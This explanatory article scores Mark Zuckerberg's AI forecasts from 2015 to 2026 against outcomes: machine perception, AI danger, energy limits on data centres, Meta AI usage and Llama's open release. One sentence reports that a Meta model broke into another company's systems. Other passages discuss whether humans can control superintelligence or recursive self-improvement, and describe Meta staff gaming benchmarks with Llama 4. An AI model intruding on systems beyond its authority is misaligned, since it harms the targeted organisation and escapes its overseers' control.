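# Mark Zuckerberg's AI predictions and how they turned out

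## 2015 to 2018: machines with better senses than people, and the dismissal of AI danger

Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 and is still its chief executive. The company, which has called itself Meta since 2021, also owns Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Since 2015 Zuckerberg has made public forecasts about artificial intelligence, often with a timeframe in years, in interviews, calls with investors, testimony before Congress and long posts. Some forecasts are about the whole field, such as how soon computers will see better than people, and others are about what Meta will build and how many people will use it. His record differs between the two kinds, so it helps to judge them separately.

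When Zuckerberg predicts that Meta will build something by a certain year, he also decides how much money and how many engineers go into it. He gains from being believed, too, since optimism about AI helps Meta recruit researchers and defend its spending. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, put Meta's expected capital expenditure for 2026 at $135 billion to $145 billion, with AI infrastructure as the main driver. Zuckerberg's forecasts may still be right, but his stake in them is a reason to read their wording closely.

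Scoring one of Zuckerberg's forecasts requires its exact wording, the date he made it, its deadline, and a measure of success. Each scored forecast is a hit, a partial hit or a miss. Some forecasts are not yet due, and others can't be checked because they had no deadline or because there is no agreed measure of success. Zuckerberg often gives ranges, especially "five to ten years", and these are judged by the later date.

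Zuckerberg often combines a forecast of what will happen and a goal he is trying to achieve in one sentence. Missing a goal is different from being wrong about the future, but a chief executive who announces a goal with a date usually wants listeners to think he is likely to meet it.

Llama is the family of language models that Meta released between February 2023 and April 2025. Its weights were open, meaning that anyone could download the trained models and run them. Muse is the family that followed Llama. Meta AI is the company's assistant, available in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger and as a separate app.

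### Better than people at seeing, hearing and language

Zuckerberg's first dated AI forecast was that computers would outdo people at the basic senses within five to ten years. The entry *Mark Zuckerberg* on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that lists AI predictions, dates the forecast to 2016, cites his post "Building Jarvis" as the source and marks the forecast incorrect. But the quotation in the entry is older and comes from a different source.

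By mid-2015, Zuckerberg had said in a question-and-answer session reported by Trusted Reviews that Facebook aimed to build AI systems "better than humans at our primary senses". He gave no date for achieving this. For vision, he meant recognising everything in an image or video, including the context. For listening and language, he meant turning speech into text, translating between any languages and answering any question asked in ordinary words.

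Zuckerberg set a deadline that November in an interview with the business magazine Fast Company. Business Insider India's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (2015) quoted the interview on 16 November. He said "one of our goals for the next five to 10 years" was to get above human level at "all of the primary human senses". He counted "general cognition" among these senses but left taste and smell for later.

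Zuckerberg again described the goal of better-than-human perception at Facebook's developer conference on 12 April 2016 (Fortune, 2016). On an earnings call two weeks later, he came closer to a forecast. According to BigDataWire's *AI to Surpass Human Perception in 5 to 10 Years, Zuckerberg Says* (2016), he thought it "possible" that computers would be better than people at seeing, hearing and language in five to ten years, but added, "That doesn't mean that the computers will be thinking or be generally better".

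The last version of the prediction is in *Building Jarvis*, which Zuckerberg posted on Facebook on 19 December 2016. In it, he recalled having "previously predicted" systems more accurate than people at each of the senses, including touch, and wrote that the year had made him more confident. The design magazine Dwell reprinted the text as *Mark Zuckerberg Introduces His Smart Butler, Jarvis, to the World*.

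| Date | Occasion | Abilities named | Form | End of the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | Online questions and answers | Vision, listening | Goal | No deadline |
| November 2015 | Fast Company interview | Vision, hearing, language, general cognition | Goal | November 2025 |
| April 2016 | Earnings call | Seeing, hearing, language | Forecast ("possible") | April 2026 |
| December 2016 | "Building Jarvis" | Vision, hearing, touch, language | Forecast, restated | April 2026, counted from the call |

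Over eighteen months, Zuckerberg's claim went from a company goal to a possibility to a prediction. Boys Who Cried AI attributes the 2015 wording to a 2016 post that does not contain it. The error matters because only one of the two versions includes general cognition. The April 2016 version is the fairest to score, because it is a forecast with a date and Zuckerberg said what it left out.

### What Jarvis taught him

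Zuckerberg's personal project for 2016 was Jarvis, a home assistant named after the butler program in the Iron Man films. He built it in about 100 hours, and it controlled the lights, temperature, music and front door in response to typed or spoken commands. Much of the difficulty was unrelated to AI. For example, he had to find a 1950s toaster because modern ones don't let you push the bread down while the power is off.

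Zuckerberg learned more from the AI parts. Keywords were enough to control the lights but not to choose music, because "play someone like you", "play someone like adele" and "play some adele" are requests for a song, a recommendation and a playlist, respectively. The door camera system first detected that a face was present and then matched it against a list of expected guests. It needed several angles because no system of the time could identify a person from the back of the head. Speech recognition systems were more specialized than they appeared. One trained on people talking to a search engine did worse on people talking to each other, and one that worked at close range did worse from across a room. He concluded that general systems were further off than they might seem.

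He wrote that all these parts were variants of one technique, pattern recognition, in which a computer learns from many labelled examples to classify new ones. He said "we still do not know how to take an idea from one domain" and use it in another. He guessed that, without a fundamental breakthrough, another 1,000 hours of work would not have given him a system able to learn new skills by itself.

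Zuckerberg had set out the theory behind this early in the project, in a post that a blog later copied as *Mark Zuckerberg's Words on AI* (2016). AI lacked common sense, he wrote, and the best guess at how to supply it was unsupervised learning, in which a system learns how the world works by observing it, without a person naming everything. He called some people's expectation that cheaper computing alone would lead to general AI "incorrect", because nobody understood how general learning works.

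Zuckerberg's guess about method was good, because language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text in huge unlabelled collections, which is close to what he described. He was less right about computing power. Researchers improved the design of the networks and trained them on far more data with far more computing power, and the ability to carry ideas between domains came with the scale, without researchers first solving the theory of general learning. In August 2026, in *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg described a personal agent that monitors his sleep, comments on his training, helps him prototype ideas and plans baking recipes for him and his daughter. He had set no date for such an agent in 2016, so there is no dated prediction to score, but the agent has the transfer between tasks that Jarvis lacked.

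### Scoring the senses

Zuckerberg's prediction about language was correct. Current assistants translate, summarise and answer open questions, the tasks he named in 2015, in more languages than any one person speaks. They still make mistakes that a careful reader would not, but so do most people, and he predicted only that AI would be better than people.

Vision is harder to judge because the result depends on the measure. Machines had outperformed people at labelling photographs before Zuckerberg made his forecast. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) an error rate of 4.9% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, against 5.1% for a trained person. Zuckerberg plainly meant more than labelling, because he said on the earnings call that Facebook's systems did not "deeply understand" a photo or a video, and that in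 five or ten years they would.

Zuckerberg named no test for that broader kind of seeing. Boys Who Cried AI grants that AI systems match or exceed people on narrow benchmarks, but denies that they do so across vision, hearing, language and general cognition as a whole. Because that judgement also covers cognition, it does not settle whether AI matches or exceeds people in vision alone.

A model could label ten thousand photographs more accurately than a tired person and still misread a picture that people find easy, in which case it would not meet the standard of "better than people". The prediction about vision was partly right, because machines beat people at labelling photographs, but the wider claim that they see better than people is unproven.

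The prediction about hearing divides in much the same way. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong et al., October 2016) reported that a Microsoft system matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. Two months later, Zuckerberg wrote that no AI system was good enough to understand conversational speech. They could both be right, since transcribing a clean recording is much easier than following a conversation across a kitchen. Transcription counts as a hit. Hearing in the wider sense, with noise, several speakers and sounds other than speech, is at best a partial hit on the evidence so far. Touch appears only in the December 2016 version, with no task attached, so that part can't be checked.

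The April 2016 forecast was partly right. Its prediction about language has come true, and machines have matched people at narrow tasks such as labelling photographs and transcribing calls, but its broader claims about seeing and hearing remain unproven.

The phrase "general cognition" turns the 2015 sentence from a claim about perception into a claim that machines would think better than people by November 2025. They did not, so Boys Who Cried AI is right that the 2015 sentence failed as worded. But it stated a goal, and in 2016 Zuckerberg twice denied expecting general intelligence on that schedule, so marking him wrong on cognition holds him to a forecast he took care not to make.

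The forecast was also a goal for Facebook, but the company has done less to fulfill it than the field as a whole. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Meta has struggled to keep up with the rival AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Hate speech

Zuckerberg applied the language forecast to Facebook's own problems when he testified before the Senate on 10 April 2018. Senator John Thune asked how the company told hate speech from legitimate political argument. According to the transcript in CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), Zuckerberg replied that AI already worked well on terrorist propaganda. Of the ISIS and al Qaeda material that Facebook removed, he said, its systems flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. He said hate speech was harder because detecting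 it required understanding slurs and shades of meaning in many languages. He was "optimistic" that in five to ten years AI tools would "get into some of the nuances" and flag such posts more accurately. Until then, the company would depend on users' reports and on reviewers, with a higher error rate than he liked.

The ten years end in April 2028, so the forecast is not yet due. As worded, it is easy to meet, and language models that can explain a joke or a coded insult have probably already met the technical part. That doesn't establish whether Facebook's moderation makes fewer mistakes. The 99 percent figure doesn't either, because it was a share of what the company took down and didn't measure what stayed up or how many posts were removed by mistake.

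### "Pretty irresponsible"

In the early 2016 post, Zuckerberg had also written, "We should not be afraid of AI." He made the point more sharply on 23 July 2017, while taking questions in a live broadcast from his back garden in Palo Alto. A viewer brought up Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Earlier that month, Musk had told American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", according to *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017).

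Zuckerberg answered that he did not understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that he found it "pretty irresponsible". He predicted that in the next five to ten years AI would deliver "so many improvements in the quality of our lives" (Axios, 2017). He pointed to medicine, saying that AI was already helping doctors diagnose diseases and match patients with drugs (Fox News).

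Musk replied on Twitter two days later that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". That evening Zuckerberg posted again about the promise of AI for healthcare and self-driving cars, and mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won an award at a leading computer vision conference. Zuckerberg had support among researchers. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, complained that many people had tried and failed to teach Musk the difference between real and imaginary dangers.

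Zuckerberg's forecast of benefits runs until July 2027. It can't be checked as worded, because "so many improvements" has no measure. A handful of useful medical tools would satisfy it, so it will almost certainly look true. He could have made it checkable by predicting what share of cancers AI would catch earlier, or by what percentage it would cut road deaths.

Musk and Zuckerberg disagreed about the danger of AI, not its benefits. Musk could accept every benefit and still be worried, since a technology can cure diseases and also get out of control. Neither man named a date or a test for the danger. A catastrophe could prove Zuckerberg wrong, but ten years without one would not prove him right. The warnings concerned systems far more capable than those of 2017, and those ten years would show only that the systems built by then had not caused a catastrophe.

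What one can follow is whether the warnings still look irresponsible to people who know the technology, including those who work for him.

### The same argument in 2026

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published "The Future is for Everyone", an essay of about 6,500 words on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every way. He expected people to be using it within a few years. In a change of tone, he wrote that the technology's challenges, like its opportunities, would probably be greater than any in living memory, and that "We should take this very seriously." He was still impatient with pessimists. He found it surprising that the talk of many AI developers was "so filled with doom", and he did not understand why people who expected AI to end most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future".

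This is a better argument than the one he made in 2017, when he scolded a critic for raising the alarm. Here he pointed out that his competitors describe a mortal danger and build it anyway, and it is fair to ask them why.

Zuckerberg's main reply to the fear of AI is that concentrated power is the greater danger. He argues that if AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions may hold it, everyone else has to trust those institutions, and history gives little reason to expect an absolute power to stay benevolent. He also argues that people disagree about what makes a good life, so no small group of experts, and no machine, can settle the matter for them. He therefore wants everyone to have superintelligence, with a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". In a passage that Chan and Ortutay quoted, he added that most other labs build for companies and governments, and that if those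 labs led, the balance would tilt towards institutions.

This is a strong answer to the danger of tyranny, but it works only if whoever holds a superintelligent system also controls it. Spreading such systems widely would then let people check one another, but without that control it would multiply the problem. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked why Meta thought that it, "or anyone", could control something so much more capable. Chan and Ortutay reported that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems only days before the essay appeared. A break-in is far less serious than a loss of control over society, but it is a small example of what the essay assumed would not happen.

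Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI, but objected that if everyone used systems Meta designed, Meta would be the winner.

Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which makes the Muse models. On 22 November 2026 he wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". He was responding to work that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had done with the company's model Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without human limits, or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief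 makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Some accounts say he also warned of extinction, but the passages that Giella and Lichtenberg quoted are about people losing control.

Wang attacked the belief that superintelligence is inevitable as "lazy thinking", and after the post caused an uproar he insisted that the path could still change. He did not say that disaster was certain, but his worry resembles Musk's in 2017, and by the standard Zuckerberg set in his garden broadcast, he would have to call his own AI chief irresponsible. Musk had also changed his position, and on the same Sunday he promised that SpaceX would use a good deal of superintelligence.

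Neither Wang's quoted statements nor any position of Meta's in the two reports supports an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement, though some accounts say Meta backs one. The call for a ban in Giella's report came from Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, and concerned superintelligence. Wang objected to self-improvement without constraints. He attributed a milder position to Zuckerberg, that all labs, including Meta, should devote "the vast majority of compute" to serving people and customers rather than to self-improvement. That would still leave some compute for self-improvement, and "vast majority" is not a specific figure that outsiders could check.

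## 2024: electricity as the limit on AI, and Meta AI as the most used assistant

In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview published in April 2024, on the day Meta released the first Llama 3 models, Zuckerberg predicted that electricity would hold AI back before money did. He also had a new reason for doubting the AI disasters he had dismissed in 2017. He thought physical constraints made it unlikely that AI would go from somewhat intelligent to extremely intelligent overnight, as some people feared. That summer he predicted that Meta AI would be the world's most used assistant by the end of the year.

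### Why electricity would run short

Zuckerberg argued that for several years even companies with plenty of money could not buy enough GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models. By early 2024 that shortage was easing, so companies were planning to spend heavily on data centres. He expected them to "run into energy constraints" before more spending stopped being worthwhile.

Governments heavily regulate new power plants and the transmission lines that cross public land and other people's property. Zuckerberg spoke of "many years of lead time". When Patel asked whether the problem was ultimately money, if a company had a trillion dollars, Zuckerberg answered, "I think it's time." He said Meta would probably build bigger clusters of chips if it could get the energy.

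Zuckerberg said many data centres at the time drew 50 or 100 megawatts, and a big one perhaps 150. The next steps would be 300 megawatts, 500 and then a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nobody had built a gigawatt data centre. He said it was "only a matter of time but it's not going to be next year", and that some of these projects would take "some number of years".

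Patel asked whether Amazon already had a 950-megawatt site, and Zuckerberg didn't know. Amazon had just bought a campus beside a Pennsylvania nuclear plant that might eventually supply it with 960 megawatts, but no building there was using that much power. Many announcements of gigawatt data centres also give the power a site might eventually receive rather than the power it uses.

### How many chips a gigawatt runs

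The answer depends on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks them by IT power, the capacity needed for computing equipment alone. To estimate the power of the whole site, including cooling, Epoch usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others.

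Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis that belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, its first cluster had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 239 megawatts of IT power. That gives the following sum:

- 239 million watts divided by 110,000 chips is about 2,170 watts per chip, including its share of the servers and network.
- Multiplying by 1.4 for cooling and other overheads gives about 3,040 watts.
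- A billion watts divided by 3,040 is about 329,000 chips.

A rougher method gives nearly the same result. Epoch AI elsewhere multiplies a chip's own power by 2.5 to cover the whole facility. These chips are rated at 1,200 watts, so each would need 3,000 watts. With the more efficient cooling of a large cloud company, the gigawatt would power about 384,000 chips.

Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta's largest single clusters had 22,000 or 24,000 chips. The gigawatt site he was talking about would run about fourteen times as many, and each new chip has about two and a half times the computing power of the H100s in those clusters. The site would therefore have roughly 35 times the computing power of Meta's largest cluster at the time.

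### The first gigawatt site

Zuckerberg was right to say "not next year" about a gigawatt data center, since none reached that size in 2025. The largest site at the end of that year was in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs its own chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts it at 626 megawatts of IT power in late December 2025, or about 750 with cooling. Five more buildings brought it to 910 megawatts of IT power in March 2026, or about 1,090 with cooling. It didn't pass a gigawatt of IT power alone until October 2026.

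Epoch says that these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. At the edge of that range, New Carlisle could just have reached a gigawatt in the last days of 2025, but March 2026, almost two years after the interview, is much more likely.

Musk claimed the record earlier, announcing in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*. Epoch AI's estimate for that January is 239 megawatts, or about 335 with cooling, which is well short of a gigawatt even allowing for a reasonable margin of error. In April the site had 490 megawatts. It then grew very fast, and by the end of November Epoch listed it as the largest in the world.

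| Site | Companies | Operating IT power, late November 2026 | Planned IT power | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | Early 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 824 MW | Complete |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 1,022 MW | 2028 |
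| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Below 636 MW | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

Abilene reached its full planned size on 1 November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Its total power, including cooling, is just below or just above a gigawatt, depending on the multiplier used.

Meta has done worse against its own announcements. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Prometheus would come online in 2026, and he cited a research firm's report that Meta was on track to be the first AI lab with a gigawatt cluster. Amazon and Anthropic reached a gigawatt first, followed by SpaceXAI. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* (2026) gives Meta's target as a gigawatt of working AI capacity in central Ohio by the end of 2026. A month before that deadline, Prometheus had 676 megawatts, or at most about 950 with cooling included, so Meta will probably miss the target. Epoch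 AI's *Meta Prometheus* forecasts that the site will not reach a gigawatt of IT power until July 2028.

Outside forecasters were also too optimistic about Prometheus. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that it would pass a gigawatt, including cooling, in May 2026.

Zuckerberg has said Hyperion could grow to five gigawatts over several years, about three times what Epoch projects for 2028. He wrote in January 2025 that Meta would bring about a gigawatt of computing online that year, but that figure was for all its data centres combined, so it does not conflict with what he told Patel.

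### Was energy the main limit?

Prometheus is good evidence for Zuckerberg's argument. Meta put many of its chips in weatherproof tents, which go up quickly, and had gas plants built next to them. By the end of August 2026, twelve tents in the north of the site looked finished but had no power. Six were waiting for a plant due to start that autumn, and the other six may have to wait until the middle of 2028. Satellite pictures can't show whether the tents already contain chips, but Meta is unlikely to have planned to leave some of them without power for two years.

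Microsoft also had chips it could not plug in. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he was now short of "warm shells", finished buildings with power, rather than chips. In Memphis, the local grid could not supply Colossus 2, so Musk's company bought a mothballed power plant across the state line in Mississippi and installed gas turbines there. Epoch suggests it may have chosen that site because approval would come faster. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, lists about 1,140 megawatts of turbines that Musk's company has arranged to rent from a single supplier.

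Meta has also made nuclear power deals. Cleanview lists a 2.1-gigawatt contract with Vistra, a 20-year contract for Constellation's Clinton plant in Illinois, a planned 1.2-gigawatt campus with Oklo and a partnership with TerraPower. Meta would not need all of these if it had easy access to electricity. But they do little to ease the shortage over the next few years, because the Clinton plant was already running and Oklo's reactors have yet to be built.

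Still, Zuckerberg's "many years of lead time" was too pessimistic. Colossus 2 went from cleared land to 946 megawatts of IT power in under sixteen months, and New Carlisle took about two years to reach 910 megawatts. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch follows. Zuckerberg had pictured large power plants and long transmission lines, but builders avoided much of that by burning gas on site, which costs more and causes more local pollution.

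They could afford to, because electricity costs much less than building and equipping the site. A gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build and equip, going by Epoch's figures for Colossus 2 and New Carlisle. Spread over five years, that is $7.6 billion a year. With cooling, and running at about 70% of capacity, the site uses some 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $0.8 billion at ten cents each. Paying double for electricity would add another $0.8 billion a year, about the cost of leaving the equipment idle for five or six weeks. Epoch argued more broadly in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) that the United States has enough ways to generate more power and that AI companies will pay for them.

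The growth of the largest sites also fits this view. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Computing capacity grew faster because newer chips do more computing per watt, which eases the energy limit without new power plants.

Money has become a tighter limit than it was in 2024. In June 2026, Epoch calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Two months later, after studying Anthropic's plans, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reported capital spending of $31.1 billion in three months and only $784 million of free cash flow. Meta now funds part of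 its construction with outside money. Zuckerberg announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas.

The chip shortage also did not end as completely as Zuckerberg suggested. Memory chips became scarce and expensive from late 2025, when AI servers began to take much more of the supply. Political opposition can also stop a site that has both money and chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists such opposition, along with grid capacity and permits, among the constraints tightening in the United States.

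On the July 2026 call, Zuckerberg said there was "just nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". Companies were offering Meta well over what it had paid for its computing capacity. Compute requires chips, buildings and electricity, so his remark doesn't show which is scarcest. Better evidence comes from Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, who said the company was making sure it would have land and power for 2028 and would decide about chips and other expensive items later. This order makes sense if power takes longest to get, as Zuckerberg had said it would. It also lets Meta put off most of the spending until it knows how much capacity it needs.

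The forecast about the first gigawatt site was correct, and the claim that energy would be the main limit was partly correct. Companies ran into power shortages before they ran out of capital, and the shortages delayed finished buildings and changed where and how companies built. But they slowed companies more often by months than by years, and chips also remained scarce.

Zuckerberg's inference about safety is weaker than either prediction, because power shortages limit how fast anyone can add hardware but not how much the software on existing hardware can improve.

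### The most used assistant

In Meta's results statement of 31 July 2024, Zuckerberg said that Meta AI was "on track to be the most used AI assistant in the world" by the end of the year. The prediction was plausible because Meta could reach people who weren't looking for an assistant. Three months earlier, Zuckerberg had told Patel that people would be able to ask Meta AI anything from the search box at the top of Facebook and Messenger.

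Zuckerberg did not define "most used". At the end of August 2024, Meta AI had 400 million monthly users but only 40 million daily users, according to The Information, a technology news site. At about the same time, he gave a figure of 185 million weekly users.

| Date | Meta AI | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 400 million monthly, 185 million weekly, 40 million daily | 200 million weekly | – |
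| December 2024 | Nearly 600 million monthly | 300 million weekly | – |
| January 2025 | 700 million monthly | – | – |
| March 2025 | – | 500 million weekly; 600 million monthly and 160 million daily (Google's estimates) | 350 million monthly, 35 million daily |
| May 2025 | 1 billion monthly | – | 400 million monthly |
| October 2025 | More than 1 billion monthly | 800 million weekly | 650 million monthly |
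| Early 2026 | – | About 900 million weekly | 750 million monthly |
| July 2026 | Daily users up 60% since the Muse Spark upgrade; no total | – | – |

The companies announced most of these numbers themselves. The exceptions are the daily count for Meta AI, the March 2025 figures for Gemini, and Google's estimates for ChatGPT. The last two came out in an antitrust case against Google.

Meta preferred to announce monthly users and OpenAI weekly ones, so the two cannot be compared directly. The ratios allow a rough conversion. In August 2024, Meta AI's weekly users were 46% of its monthly users and its daily users 10%. For ChatGPT in March 2025, monthly users were 1.2 times the weekly number and daily users about a third of it. If the same ratios held in December 2024, the deadline looked like this:

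| December 2024 | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | Nearly 600 million | About 360 million (estimate) |
| Weekly users | About 280 million (estimate) | 300 million |
| Daily users | About 60 million (estimate) | About 95 million (estimate) |

Meta AI is easily the most used assistant by monthly users, roughly tied for first by weekly users, and behind by daily users. The monthly and daily results would hold even if the estimates were off by a fair amount.

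The best argument that the prediction came true is that Zuckerberg meant the number of people using the assistant, and monthly users are an ordinary industry measure of that. Meta AI led by that measure even though it had not yet launched in the European Union. Meta planned to reach people by putting the assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram, so this argument would still count users who only came across it there.

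The strongest argument that the forecast missed depends on what "used" means. Someone who asks one question through a search box adds as much to a monthly count as someone who works with an assistant all day. ChatGPT had more users on a typical day, and they had to open a separate app or website to reach it. It would be odd to call Meta AI the most used assistant when fewer people used it on a typical day. The 2024 forecast is a partial hit because it was correct by monthly users, the measure most favorable to Meta.

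In January 2025 Zuckerberg raised the target, saying he expected Meta AI to become "the leading assistant serving more than 1 billion ..." that year. He told shareholders in May that it had reached a billion monthly users, meeting that part of the forecast seven months early. But it did not become the leading assistant. By October ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Meta AI had about 460 million if 46% of its monthly users still used it each week. ChatGPT had probably about matched Meta AI in monthly users too.

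Meta has since talked more about growth than totals. In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that 60% more people were using Meta AI each day since the company had rebuilt it around Muse Spark, the first of the Muse models. He did not give the starting number. If it was 100 million, a tenth of the billion monthly users, Meta AI would now have 160 million daily users, the same as Google's estimate for ChatGPT in March 2025.

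### The Muse agent

Meta's newest product in this area is a separate personal agent, also called Muse, meant to carry out tasks around the clock as well as answer questions. Zuckerberg said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. Reports differ on when it was released. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, says August, while Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) says people had set up the accounts within a month and a half, which would mean an early September release.

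Ten million accounts is a quick start, equal to between 2% and 3% of the two countries' population. But the figure counts accounts, not active users, so it can't be added to Meta AI's figure or compared with ChatGPT's weekly count.

Zuckerberg had made a much larger forecast on the July call, before Muse was out. He predicted that in five years, by July 2031, billions of people would have a personal agent working for them all day, and he called any other outcome "extremely unlikely". He said only that someone would build such an agent, not that Meta would. He also loosened the deadline by adding "or whatever period of time you want".

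## July 2024: Llama as the industry standard, and the later retreat from open release

On 23 July 2024, Zuckerberg published an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta released Llama 3.1 the same day. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) described him as an unexpected champion of open source, at odds with OpenAI and Google.

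### The letter

Zuckerberg began by predicting that AI would develop the way Linux had. Large technology companies had once each built a closed version of the Unix operating system. Programmers took up Linux because it was cheaper and they could change its code, and in time it became more advanced and more secure than the closed versions.

Zuckerberg wrote that developers want to adapt models using their own data, keep that data off other companies' servers, and avoid depending on a supplier that can change its model, prices or terms. He said running the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much as running GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model.

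He also explained why Meta could afford to give its models away. Meta did not sell access to them, so releasing them for free would not reduce its revenue. He expected competition to stay so close that "open sourcing any given model isn't giving away a massive advantage". Meta would also benefit if other companies built tools and chips that worked well with Llama. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way.

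Zuckerberg made three forecasts in the letter. He predicted that the release of Llama 3.1 would be a turning point at which "most developers begin to primarily use open source". He also predicted that open-source AI would become the industry standard, with Llama playing the role that Linux had played. Finally, he wrote that starting in 2025, "we expect future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry".

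Zuckerberg repeated the last of these predictions in January 2025, when he wrote that Llama 4 would become the leading state-of-the-art model that year. On an earnings call on 29 January, he said 2025 could well be the year when Llama and open source became both the most advanced and the most widely used AI models. Nine days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best models at reasoning. Zuckerberg responded that there would be a global open-source standard and that, for national advantage, it should be American.

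### Whether Llama was open source

Software is open source if anyone may read, change and share its code for any purpose. Llama's licence was more restrictive. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed separate permission from Meta, which excluded Meta's largest competitors. Meta also banned some uses and required developers to put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they built from it. It withheld rights to Llama 4 from companies based in the European Union.

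The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open source, said Llama's licence did not qualify. Its definition for AI, published in October 2024, also requires developers to share their training code and detailed information about the training data, which Meta did not do. Fortune (2025) noted that many people shared the objection, but that Meta had opened more of its best models than most large technology companies had.

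"Open weights" describes Llama more accurately than "open source". Most developers could download Llama, adapt it and sell products built on it, which was most of what Zuckerberg had said they wanted. But the comparison with Linux is weaker, because thousands of programmers improve one shared version of Linux, whereas Llama's users could only adapt their own copies. Only Meta could train the next Llama, so the project depended on Meta's next model being good.

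### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It announced that Maverick had come second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, not the version it released. The experimental version was tuned to give answers voters would like, which tended to be long, chatty and full of emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own rules. The public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported later that month that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the site before the launch.

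The Decoder also reported a more serious accusation from inside Meta, that staff had manipulated benchmark results. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained the models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He said Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. Using different models this way is misleading, but it isn't the same as training on test questions, which LeCun did not allege.

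Meta had also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters. It was still in training, but Meta said it already beat leading rivals on several science and mathematics tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that the company had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released Behemoth, and there has been no Llama 5.

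Zuckerberg's forecast that Llama would lead the industry from 2025 was wrong. Even the version of Llama 4 tuned to appeal to LMArena voters ranked second, and Meta stopped developing Llama models after that release. His January 2025 forecast for Llama 4 was wrong for the same reason.

### Qwen overtakes Llama

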